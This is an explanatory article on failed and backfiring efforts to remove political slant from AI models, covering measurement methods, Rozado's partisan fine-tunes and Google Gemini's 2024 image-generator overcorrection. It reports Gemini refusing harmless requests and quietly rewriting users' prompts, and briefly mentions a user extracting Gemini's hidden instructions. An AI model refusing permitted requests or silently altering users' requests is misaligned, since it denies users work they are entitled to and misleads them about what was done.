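# Failed and backfiring attempts to remove political slant from AI models

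## What political slant in a language model is, and the means of changing it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are language models with a conversational interface. Political slant is a model's systematic tendency to favour one political side in the content, framing or sources of its answers, or in its willingness to help. Since 2023 developers have tried to reduce it, usually after complaints that their models leaned left. Some attempts changed little, and others were followed by worse problems, most notoriously the antisemitic posts that Grok published in July 2025.

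Slant is systematic, so a single biased answer in a screenshot is weak evidence of it. A model picks its words partly at random, and the same question can draw different answers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with no bias on average can still give a biased answer on a given occasion.

A model can also be slanted without stating an opinion, since an answer with accurate facts can still favor one side by what it leaves out. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of slant: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side of an open dispute more fully than the other, amplifying the political charge of the user's question, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and declining political requests without good reason.

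### How a chatbot comes by its leanings

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, mostly web pages. At each step, the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. The corpus already contains political opinions, so nobody needs to add them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented models and sorted the documents by political leaning. About 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. A developer can change this mix, but must train the model again for the change to take effect. Retraining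 a large model takes months and a great deal of money, so developers are unlikely to do it in response to a complaint about recent answers.

A model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, continues text and is poor at answering questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns it into an assistant. The examples are mostly dialogues, and the weights are adjusted by the same prediction rule as in pretraining. Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that human raters, or a model of their ratings, score higher. One common method takes two answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The developer chooses who writes the examples, what the raters' guidelines say about politics, and which traits earn a reward. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the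 company has rewarded answers from which nobody could tell whether Claude was conservative or liberal. A round of either kind of training takes days or weeks and changes the model itself.

Researchers disagree about which of these stages introduces the slant. Ceron's team found that models' stances on eight policy issues closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, and that the direction of the slant was mostly visible in the base models already. In OLMo 3, the only model whose data they could follow through every stage, the fine-tuning data contained fewer political documents than the pretraining data, but its left-leaning documents outnumbered its right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one. This suggests that later training strengthens a lean that begins in pretraining. However, the evidence is correlational and does not establish that changing the mix of documents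 would change a model's stances.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They presented invented disputes between two countries to seven base models and the chat versions built from them, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference about China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to one. In six of the seven model families, the later training shifted the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. The models were small, the test concerned countries rather than parties, and a base model may have leanings that a forced choice between A and B doesn't reveal, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge.

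Developers can influence a model's answers through the later stages of training, though probably without erasing what pretraining left behind. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which deals with biases in general rather than politics, separates a deep part, which stayed close to its pretrained level through all later training, from a shallow part that kept growing. The total share of bias rose from 35.8% after fine-tuning to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a further round of reinforcement learning. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the training that turns a base model into an assistant had a small or moderate effect on most political questions but reversed the lean on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting.

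The remaining methods leave the model's weights unchanged. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes, every user gets the new version at once, and deleting a line undoes the change. Harrison (2025), reporting for Stanford's business school on a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, notes that many models will take a more neutral stance when prompted to. Anthropic says its system prompt has a substantial effect on Claude's answers but is not foolproof. The prompt also affects only the products that include it, so another company that builds on the same model with its own instructions gets the model without the correction.

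Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or posts and read them before answering. A developer can change which sources the search favours within hours or days. *Polistemics* (2026), which tested models as guides to elections in Germany and the Netherlands, found scores of 94 to 99% for every German party under its baseline condition, but the gaps between parties widened when the supplied information was vague, contradictory or missing. In the worst case, with the information missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke fell 28 points below its score for the others. OpenAI leaves web search out of its own measure of political bias because, it says, separate systems handle retrieval and the selection of sources. A good result on that measure is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves with search switched on.

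The last method is the output filter, a separate program that checks the finished answer and can block it. Some filters match words against a list and others use a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, and both kinds are quick to adjust. But developers built these tools to catch dangerous content. They can stop an outrageous post but can do very little about an essay that gives one side the better arguments. Fisher and colleagues note that filters have difficulty scoring political bias and setting a sensible threshold for refusing.

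### Three things people mean by removing slant

Developers could say they had removed political slant from a chatbot if it refuses to take sides, if it presents both sides equally, or if it matches the facts even where they favour one side. These three chatbots would respond differently to a user who asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. The first says the subject is politically contested and declines to take a side. The second gives two paragraphs of equal length and confidence, one on greenhouse gas emissions and one on natural cycles. The third says yes, adds that the evidence is overwhelming, and explains what remains uncertain, such as how much further warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause.

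A single refusal is easy to understand and hard to call partisan, but it is unhelpful. Fisher and colleagues add that a model that refuses more often on one side's topics becomes slanted overall. Changing the subject is not much safer, because a chatbot that answers a question about how much to spend on schools by stating the current share of the budget may appear to endorse that share.

Journalists have long called equal presentation of both sides of a settled question "false balance". *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to a well-meant wish to let readers decide for themselves, and describes how interest groups, including the tobacco industry, have used that wish to manufacture doubt. Fact-checking the weaker side does not fully solve the problem, since a false claim can sway readers even when a correction appears next to it.

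Matching the facts avoids this, but somebody has to decide what the facts are and which questions they cannot settle. The facts do not always favour the same side. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, which suits the American right more than much of the left. If the user asks whether the country should have a carbon tax, facts about its likely effects will inform the answer but not settle it, because people weigh jobs, prices and future harm differently.

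*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of neutrality for questions of that kind that a survey can test. It first excludes any answer if an alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, and answers that gave each side one short paragraph were neutral by this definition more often than any other type. Their average gap in approval was under 5%, and their approval was less than 10% below that of answers that simply agreed with the reader. The result supports presenting both sides equally, but the study included only issues that depend on values, and both sides can approve of an answer that is wrong.

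Governments have asked for both truth and neutrality. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lists "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" as separate principles, and a model can meet one without the other. The two-paragraph answer on global warming would look neutral but fail on truth. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scored four chatbots on about 3,100 political prompts, using rules from senior journalists and policy experts. Under these rules, the neutral response depends on the kind of question. For instance, a chatbot should carry out a one-sided request faithfully but correct a question's false premise. GPT-5.5 gave answers free of false claims 91.1% of the time but passed on neutrality only 74.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on neutrality, at 82.2%, but much worse on facts, at 58.9%.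 The 58.9% figure is somewhat harsh because one false claim fails a whole answer, Claude's answers contained more claims, and the automated fact-checker tended to reject claims that experts accepted.

### How researchers measure it

The oldest way to measure slant is to give the model a questionnaire written for people, usually the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option, and it places the model on an economic axis and a social axis. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the questions are asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that most of the ten models they tested often or always declined to pick an option unless the prompt forced them to. When the researchers reworded the opening question without changing its meaning,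 GPT-3.5 moved further across the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. It stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout, so the test may identify the direction of slant correctly while the exact coordinates mean little. Researchers keep using the test largely because it is easy to run at scale. The experiments in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) needed millions of responses, which would be impractical with free text.

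Tests that use mirrored pairs of prompts come closer to what users do. The tester makes the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans', and compares the results. Anthropic's version has 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics. The grader checks for even-handedness, meaning that both requests get answers of equal quality and willingness, and separately counts refusals and acknowledgements of the opposing view. However, the two requests in a pair may not deserve the same answer. If the evidence for one policy is stronger, an honest pair of essays will differ. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) examined 32 sets of paired questions about social groups and found that in about a third of them, the apparent difference became less certain once the questions spelled out the circumstances and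 the evidence. The study is a small, single-author prototype, but the objection does not depend on its results.

The remaining method is to let the model answer freely and then score its answers. People can do the scoring, as in the survey by Stray's team, but this is expensive. More often the scorer is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. OpenAI uses one to grade answers to about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five political tones from charged liberal to charged conservative. But a judge model can have a slant of its own. *PoliticsBench* (2026) calibrated three judges on control answers, with positive scores for the left and negative for the right. A plainly left-wing answer averaged 50.1 and a plainly right-wing one −62.3, but a deliberately balanced answer averaged 15.5, as if it leaned left.

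Agreement between judge models is limited evidence that their verdicts are sound, because two judges with the same lean would also agree. Anthropic reports that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, against 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of articles from xAI's encyclopedia and Wikipedia, the judge models largely agreed on the direction of bias but differed widely in how strictly they marked. Comparing judge models with people who follow written rules is a stronger check. The neutrality judge in Wilde's benchmark did fairly well on this, scoring 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy against the experts' verdicts.

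### Four ways for a correction to fail

A developer might learn that its chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage whenever the subject comes up, and try to correct this.

An attempt to remove political slant may have no lasting effect. For example, a new line in the system prompt balances the chatbot's first answer, but by the tenth message the chatbot repeats its old argument. The attempt may also overshoot, moving the model in the intended direction but too far, as when a chatbot fine-tuned on essays by critics of the minimum wage calls every wage floor theft. Its effects may spread to topics that the correction did not address, so that the answers on wages become balanced but those on abortion and policing move to the right. Or the attempt may replace one slant with another, as when the developer tells the search system to skip newspapers and the chatbot starts repeating the opinions of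 the company's owner.

These failures can occur together, and some are harder to detect than others. A developer who retests the chatbot only on the minimum wage will notice an overshoot but miss any spread to other topics. Anthropic's mirrored pairs cover many topics, but only one reply to each short prompt is scored, so the test would miss a slant that returned later in the conversation.

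## 2023 and 2024: the leftward lean is measured and the first attempts to remove it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing answers they considered politically biased. OpenAI gave no examples when it discussed these complaints, but Fortune (2023) suggested a likely one, in which ChatGPT wrote a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump.

David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, was one of the first people to test ChatGPT systematically for political slant. He asked the January 2023 version the questions from 15 online political tests and entered its answers into the tests. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, reported that 14 of the tests classed the answers as left-leaning and one as moderate. When he asked ChatGPT about its own politics,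 it mostly replied that it had none.

Rozado also tested OpenAI's filter for hateful text. He combined 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates to produce thousands of hostile comments about different groups. The filter flagged comments about women more often than the same comments about men, and comments about liberals more often than the same comments about conservatives. Retraining the chatbot would not have corrected this, because the filter was a separate model.

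OpenAI replied to its critics on 16 February 2023 in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, accepting that many of their complaints were valid. It published part of its guidelines for the human reviewers who rated ChatGPT's answers. The guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and OpenAI described any biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features". It promised clearer instructions on controversial figures and themes, more information about who the reviewers were, research to reduce bias, and a version of ChatGPT that users could adjust to their own values.

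OpenAI's guidelines already asked for neutrality, so the lean presumably came from the pretraining text or from how reviewers applied the guidelines. OpenAI did not say which. It also named no test that outsiders could use to judge its progress, and its published measure of political bias dates from 2025.

### Rozado's larger study and the objection to it

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado repeated his exercise on a much larger scale. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), he gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chat models, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and ran each questionnaire ten times per model, for a total of 2,640 runs. Each question came with randomly chosen neutral wording that urged the model to pick one of the allowed answers, and GPT-3.5 matched the reply to an option. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged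 −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, which is left-wing and libertarian. Most of the other tests also leaned left. The clearest exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of the models as centrist, and Rozado could not explain why.

Rozado gave the same questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, but he called the results inconclusive. The models scored near the centre, about where random answers would put them, so the scores don't show that the models were moderate or that the lean comes from training after pretraining. On average 42% of the base models' replies were unusable. When Rozado checked a sample of the rest by hand, he agreed with the automatic classification only 56% of the time, against 93% for the chat models. His later *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a very mild left lean in base models using three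 other methods, which fits the evidence from Ceron's team that the lean begins in pretraining.

Rozado thought the slant might be a by-product of the raters' instructions or of prevailing cultural norms, and did not claim that developers had introduced it deliberately. He also considered whether other companies had trained their models on text from ChatGPT and so inherited its lean, but doubted that this could account for all 24 models.

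The main objection is that forcing a model to choose creates opinions it would not otherwise express. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that ten had pressed the models to choose. Without that pressure, neither version of GPT-4 they tested gave any valid answers. In a sample of invalid replies from all their models, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Rozado's program repeated a question up to ten times when a model declined to choose, and about a third of GPT-4's replies were invalid, so GPT-4's score leaves out much of what it said. Brookings had run into a related problem when GPT-4 answered "not support" to two opposite statements about the SAT, the American university entrance test.

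Röttger's team then asked GPT-3.5 and a small model from the French company Mistral to argue a position in free text, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. About two thirds of the reversals on economic propositions moved the model to the right. This suggests that the questionnaire exaggerated how far left these two models stood on economics.

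Rozado replied that the results were too consistent to be random. The typical score varied by only about 8% between runs, even though the wording changed, and removing the text that urged a choice made little difference to the chat models' results. This rebuts the charge of randomness well, because random answers would not put so many models on the same side. It doesn't address the complaint about multiple choice, since all 11 questionnaires use that format, and Rozado accepted that future work should examine long, open answers. Researchers have since run such tests on newer models. The figures above describe only the chatbots of early 2024.

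### Moving a model on purpose

While OpenAI was promising to reduce bias, Rozado showed that someone could add it cheaply. In February 2023 he announced RightWingGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Davinci model, a close relative of ChatGPT. According to his description, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he designed it as a rough mirror image of ChatGPT. He wanted it to support the traditional family, low taxes and military intervention, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

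*Danger in the Machine* reports that Rozado trained the model on a small dataset of 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers to political questions. He had another model rephrase the questions to enlarge the set. The computing cost less than $300. When he tested the model on questionnaires he had not used in training, it consistently scored right of centre.

For the 2024 study, he made three models from GPT-3.5 Turbo. He trained LeftWingGPT on magazines such as *The New Yorker* and books by left-leaning writers, and RightWingGPT on *National Review* and conservative writers. He added political answers that GPT-3.5 had generated on request. Each model received 30,000 to 35,000 snippets of text, about seven million word fragments in all. *How Chatbots became Political* puts the cost of training the two at about $2,000. Both models shifted politically in the intended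 direction.

The remaining model, DepolarizingGPT, comes closest to an attempt to remove slant. Rozado trained it on 14,293 longer snippets, including material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank that tries to combine the insights of left and right. It scored closer to the centre than the two partisan models. Rozado noted that a model can also score near the centre by holding strong views on both sides that cancel out, but he judged DepolarizingGPT to be consistently moderate. A questionnaire cannot show whether the model wrote equally good essays for both sides or was factually accurate. The moderation it learned was also largely that of one think tank with its own theory of politics.

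Other researchers soon confirmed that the direction of a model's political lean was easy to change. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes a method that gives a model a question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, then trains it towards one and away from the other. The Brown team used it to shift several models left or right. Rozado's training data covered politics broadly, so his experiments could not show whether training on a single topic would also shift a model's answers on other topics. Researchers took up that question later.

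### Correcting the words as they come out

Retraining was not the only approach. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023), in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, tried to remove political bias from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without changing its weights. They borrowed a method that other researchers had devised for toxic language. At each step the program calculates how probable each possible next word w is after the text so far, x. It then repeats the calculation with an added instruction that invites politically biased writing, and takes the difference:

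Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x with the invitation)

If Δ is negative, the word is more typical of biased writing, and the program shrinks its probability towards zero.

This worked reasonably well for the six kinds of offensive text in the original research, such as threats and profanity, where the average score fell by about half. For political bias it fell by only 21%, from 0.26 to 0.21. The model could recognise political bias to some extent, classifying 63% of finished texts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Avoiding it was harder, because the slant of a sentence rarely depends on one word. The method suppressed the word "Trump" more than any other. In one example, a sentence saying that Trump was not a man of his word became one saying that the president had no idea what he was talking about, and the automatic scorer rated the new version more biased.

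Some of the apparent successes were also failures, because many outputs broke off before they reached anything controversial and a few became unintelligible. One prompt led GPT-2 to write that the American mainstream was hostile to the idea of a woman in the White House. The corrected version ended at "so hostile to the idea". Kumar and colleagues concluded that the method censors text rather than debiasing it. GPT-2 was small and old even in 2023, and the scorer sometimes disagreed with human judgement, so the exact figures don't apply to modern chatbots. Modern chatbots probably present the same difficulty, though, since a larger model can also express the same slant in other words.

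Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, looked for a similar failure in OpenAI's commercial models by comparing their answers in Polish and Swedish. Polish text comes mostly from Poland, where opinion on abortion is conservative, and Swedish text mostly from Sweden, where it is liberal. A model that absorbs opinions from its training text should therefore give more conservative answers in Polish. If OpenAI's corrections removed those opinions, the difference between the languages should shrink.

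Walker and Timoneda compared GPT-3.5, in a version they considered unfiltered, with GPT-4, which they considered heavily filtered. Each model completed the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each of three languages. They did the same in Catalan and Spanish with a sentence about Catalan independence. Two people classified the answers by hand. The table gives the estimated share of each kind of answer.

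| Answer and language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice, Polish | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Pro-choice, Swedish | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| Pro-choice, English | 49% | 95.9% |
| Against Catalan independence, Spanish | 61.2% | 39.0% |
| Against Catalan independence, Catalan | 31.1% | 8.5% |

The answers on abortion became more liberal in every language, most of all in English, where Walker and Timoneda say OpenAI had concentrated its efforts. But the gap between Swedish and Polish stayed at about 10 percentage points, and that between Spanish and Catalan at about 30. They concluded that filtering after training adds new biases without removing the old ones, and that developers should choose better training data instead.

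The persistence of the gaps is good evidence that the old differences survived, but it is much less clear that filtering caused the new lean. GPT-4 was a different model with different training data, most of which OpenAI had not disclosed, and Walker and Timoneda had no version of it without the corrections. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's behaviour is shaped mainly by fine-tuning with human reviewers, which is not a filter. The Catalan result is weaker still, because the coders recorded only whether an answer opposed independence. A model that stopped calling independence "a catastrophe" and started saying that voters should decide would appear to have moved towards independence, though many people would say it had become more neutral.

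### Training for truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether rewarding a model for accuracy, without considering politics, would make it politically neutral. They studied reward models, whose scores guide preference training. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, with similar length and style. A neutral reward model should give both sides about the same average score.

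Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher. Fulay's team then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of base model on each of four datasets, which covered scientific facts, facts about people and places, common misconceptions, and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements again scored higher, and the lean usually grew with the size of the model.

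The results by topic don't fit well with the simplest explanation of the lean, that the left is correct more often, at least on the topics tested. In the reward models trained for truth, the left lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. It was weaker on climate change than on immigration or LGBTQ rights, even though the scientific evidence clearly favours one side on the basic climate question. On taxation and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

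Political material in the training data could also explain the result. Fulay's team found such content in about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones share superficial features, such as fewer negations. To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only runs of three words. Its lean resembled the full models' on the everyday facts but not on the other three sets, so style can explain only part of the result.

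There are at least two possible explanations. A base model may have learned in pretraining that careful factual writing, such as science journalism, also tends to express left-leaning views. Training it to favour facts would then make it favour those views too. Or GPT-3.5, which wrote the test statements, may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can carry the biases of the model that wrote them, but they don't identify the cause. They tested only reward models, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

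### Grok starts on the left

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Musk saw it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Rozado began his large study in December 2023 and tested Grok in its regular mode. Like most of its competitors, Grok came out left of centre. The Decoder found this surprising given Musk's campaign against what he calls the "woke mind virus".

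A founder's politics evidently do not shape a model by default. It is unclear from Grok's early scores whether xAI tried and failed to correct the lean or hardly tried, since the company did not promise to publish Grok's system prompt until May 2025. xAI has described Grok as "a truth-seeking AI", but if Fulay's results carry over to chatbots, that aim would not necessarily have made it politically centrist.

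Musk later promoted Grok as the most "based" of the chatbots, meaning least affected by liberal dogma. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported in May 2025 that he had also shared research placing it closer to the centre than its rivals. The same article notes that Grok often contradicted him, for instance on immigration and transgender issues. Even a chatbot at the centre of American opinion would disagree with Musk fairly often. Making Grok neutral was therefore a different aim from making it agree with its owner, and a change that served one could work against the other.

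## February 2024: Google's image generator overcorrects

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The company had been trying to correct a demographic bias, the tendency of image generators to draw white people and men by default, but many people saw the results as political.

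The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post with four images Gemini produced in response to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father. They showed a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin, all in colonial clothes. The same account posted images of an Indian woman as pope and a Black woman as a Viking. According to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, other images showed Black and Asian people as Nazi-era soldiers, though AP could not verify what prompts users had typed.

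Gemini did not do this every time. Shortly before the shutdown, a Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a beautiful woman and several other people, and got white people. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* shows a result for the Founding Fathers from 21 February with almost only white men in wigs. Google promised an immediate fix that same day, so it may already have changed the generator. It is unclear how often Gemini got history wrong.

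### The bias Google wanted to correct

Image generators learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and reproduce the associations in them. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and every picture showed what appeared to be a young white man. They also quote a Bloomberg analysis in which another image generator, Stable Diffusion, rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges. The Washington Post found that a later version of Stable Diffusion drew only non-white people as recipients of social services, although 63% of Americans on food stamps were white.

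Google had apparently seen racial stereotypes in its own product. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation, says early prototypes of Gemini's image generator produced them.

Correcting this bias in the training data would require sorting through billions of pictures and captions. In July 2022, OpenAI took an easier approach and began adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without showing them the change.

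### From the request to the picture

Gemini reworked each image request and passed it to Imagen 2, the Google model that generated the pictures, according to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*. Such rewriting is common because a short request leaves many details open. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E for a banana, a language model first expanded the request into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background.

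Google says it tuned the feature to show a range of people. The evidence that Gemini did this by adding words to requests comes from outsiders. In *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), Ars Technica inferred that the system inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had earlier got Gemini to reveal its instructions and saw that the rewritten requests mentioned different ethnicities. Albergotti's *Google’s AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that Google modified users' prompts without their knowledge.

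A chatbot can invent instructions when a user asks to see them, so Gostev's finding is not conclusive. An unverified screenshot on Know Your Meme supports it indirectly. In it, a user asks for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declines but offers a description with the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user had not mentioned any, which would make sense if the system had added those words to the request.

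Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, suggested another possibility to The Washington Post. The system might have generated more pictures than it displayed and moved those showing people with darker skin to the front. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

If the outsiders are right about the added words, Gemini would have added something like "a South Asian woman" to a request for a picture of a lawyer and sent the longer request to Imagen 2, which would have drawn a South Asian woman in a law office. Another user who typed the same words might have gotten a Black man or a white woman. None of these pictures would be false, because the users left race and gender open and real lawyers vary in both. Over many requests, the added details would have offset the model's tendency to draw white men.

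Suppose the next user asks for German soldiers in 1943. Gemini adds a similar detail, and Imagen 2 draws an Asian woman in a German uniform. The process is the same as before, but the picture is historically false because this army was overwhelmingly white and male. The user did not mention race because the country and date had largely settled it, so a rule that adds variety whenever a request doesn't specify race will get this case wrong. OpenAI's 2022 rule also applied when race was unspecified, and Ars Technica notes that it too produced some awkward pictures at first.

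Asking Gemini for accuracy did not reliably help. Quartz describes a user who asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and received images of a female ruler and men of various races.

Instructions of this kind can also do too little. In Baum and Villasenor's tests, DALL-E tended to add "diverse" when it rewrote the prompt "a group of rich people", but not when it rewrote "rich people". Even with "a group of" in the prompt, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed a mixture of skin tones. Albergotti reports that ChatGPT's instructions at the time were not to give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race, but when he asked for a group of orthopaedic surgeons, he got five white men.

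### What the instruction costs in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a request for diversity distorts pictures of the past. They used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion because Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. They compiled 756 records of groups that took part in historical events, and used GPT-4o with Wikipedia articles to label each group's race or gender. They then requested pictures of each group with and without a phrase calling for diversity, and used a separate program to classify the faces.

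For race, the test was whether each of seven racial groups was correctly present in or absent from the picture. DALL-E 3 was right 64.9% of the time without the added phrase and about 56.5% with it. Without the phrase, its pictures contained about 1.3 racial groups too many on average, and the phrase raised this to about two.

The team also tested a remedy in which a language model read Wikipedia passages about who had taken part in the event and added the facts to the request before it reached the image model. With the phrase calling for diversity still included, accuracy rose to about 69%, higher than with no phrase at all. The exact figures depend on an automatic face classifier and on labels that two human checkers found to be about 93% correct. Still, the experiment suggests a developer can ask for variety without making historical pictures less accurate if the system checks the history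 first.

### Google's explanation

Google published its account on 23 February in Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that people who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

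Raghavan described excessive refusals as a separate problem. He wrote that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and had started treating harmless requests as sensitive. He said that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that image, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group.

The refusals mattered because they seemed to apply to one group. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* cites a report by the technology newsletter Stratechery that Gemini appeared to refuse every request for a picture of white men. Platformer attributed this to the rewriting of prompts, whereas Raghavan attributed it to a separate cause. AP found on 23 February that Gemini would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Google had switched off pictures of people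 by then, so AP's test is weak evidence of how Gemini behaved before.

Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked, why the model had grown more cautious, or how Google had failed to notice either problem before the launch. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin addressed the last point in early March. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, quotes him saying the errors were mostly due to "not thorough testing". He added that Gemini was now at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. That figure is not very reassuring, because the original errors evidently arose in cases Google had not covered.

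### A chosen ideology or a badly scoped rule

The reaction was partisan almost immediately, although the correction did not concern parties or policies. Elon Musk, a Google competitor, denounced Gemini's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". The New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page, and House Republicans shared the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Quiroz-Gutierrez links the affair to a $90 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company.

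Americans disagree, largely along party lines, about whether institutions should deliberately increase the representation of minorities, so a rule that did this even where it contradicted history looked like one side's position taken to an extreme. DiResta writes in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that even users who explicitly asked for white Founding Fathers or male popes got an edited result. The correction went too far and extended to historical subjects, which made a product with a demographic bias appear politically slanted as well.

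The correction also worked against its own purpose. Ars Technica cites The Verge's point that some of the pictures in effect erased the history of race and gender discrimination. For example, a racially mixed group of Founding Fathers hides the fact that white men kept everyone else out of power.

Many critics argued that Google had chosen this outcome. Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024), a conservative commentary on reporting by The Free Press, called it intentional in its headline. It relied on former insiders who said Google had put social engineering ahead of technology, and on a 2017 memo in which the engineer James Damore attacked the company's "ideological echo chamber". The insiders' accounts and the memo are evidence about Google's culture, and Hot Air concedes that the memo may not directly explain what Gemini did. The technology writer Ben Thompson also blamed the company's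 culture and called for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign.

The critics are right that Google chose the direction of the correction deliberately. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said that Google designs its image generation "to reflect our global user base" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). He said Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests and adjust it for historical ones. Google thus defended the aim but admitted applying it too widely.

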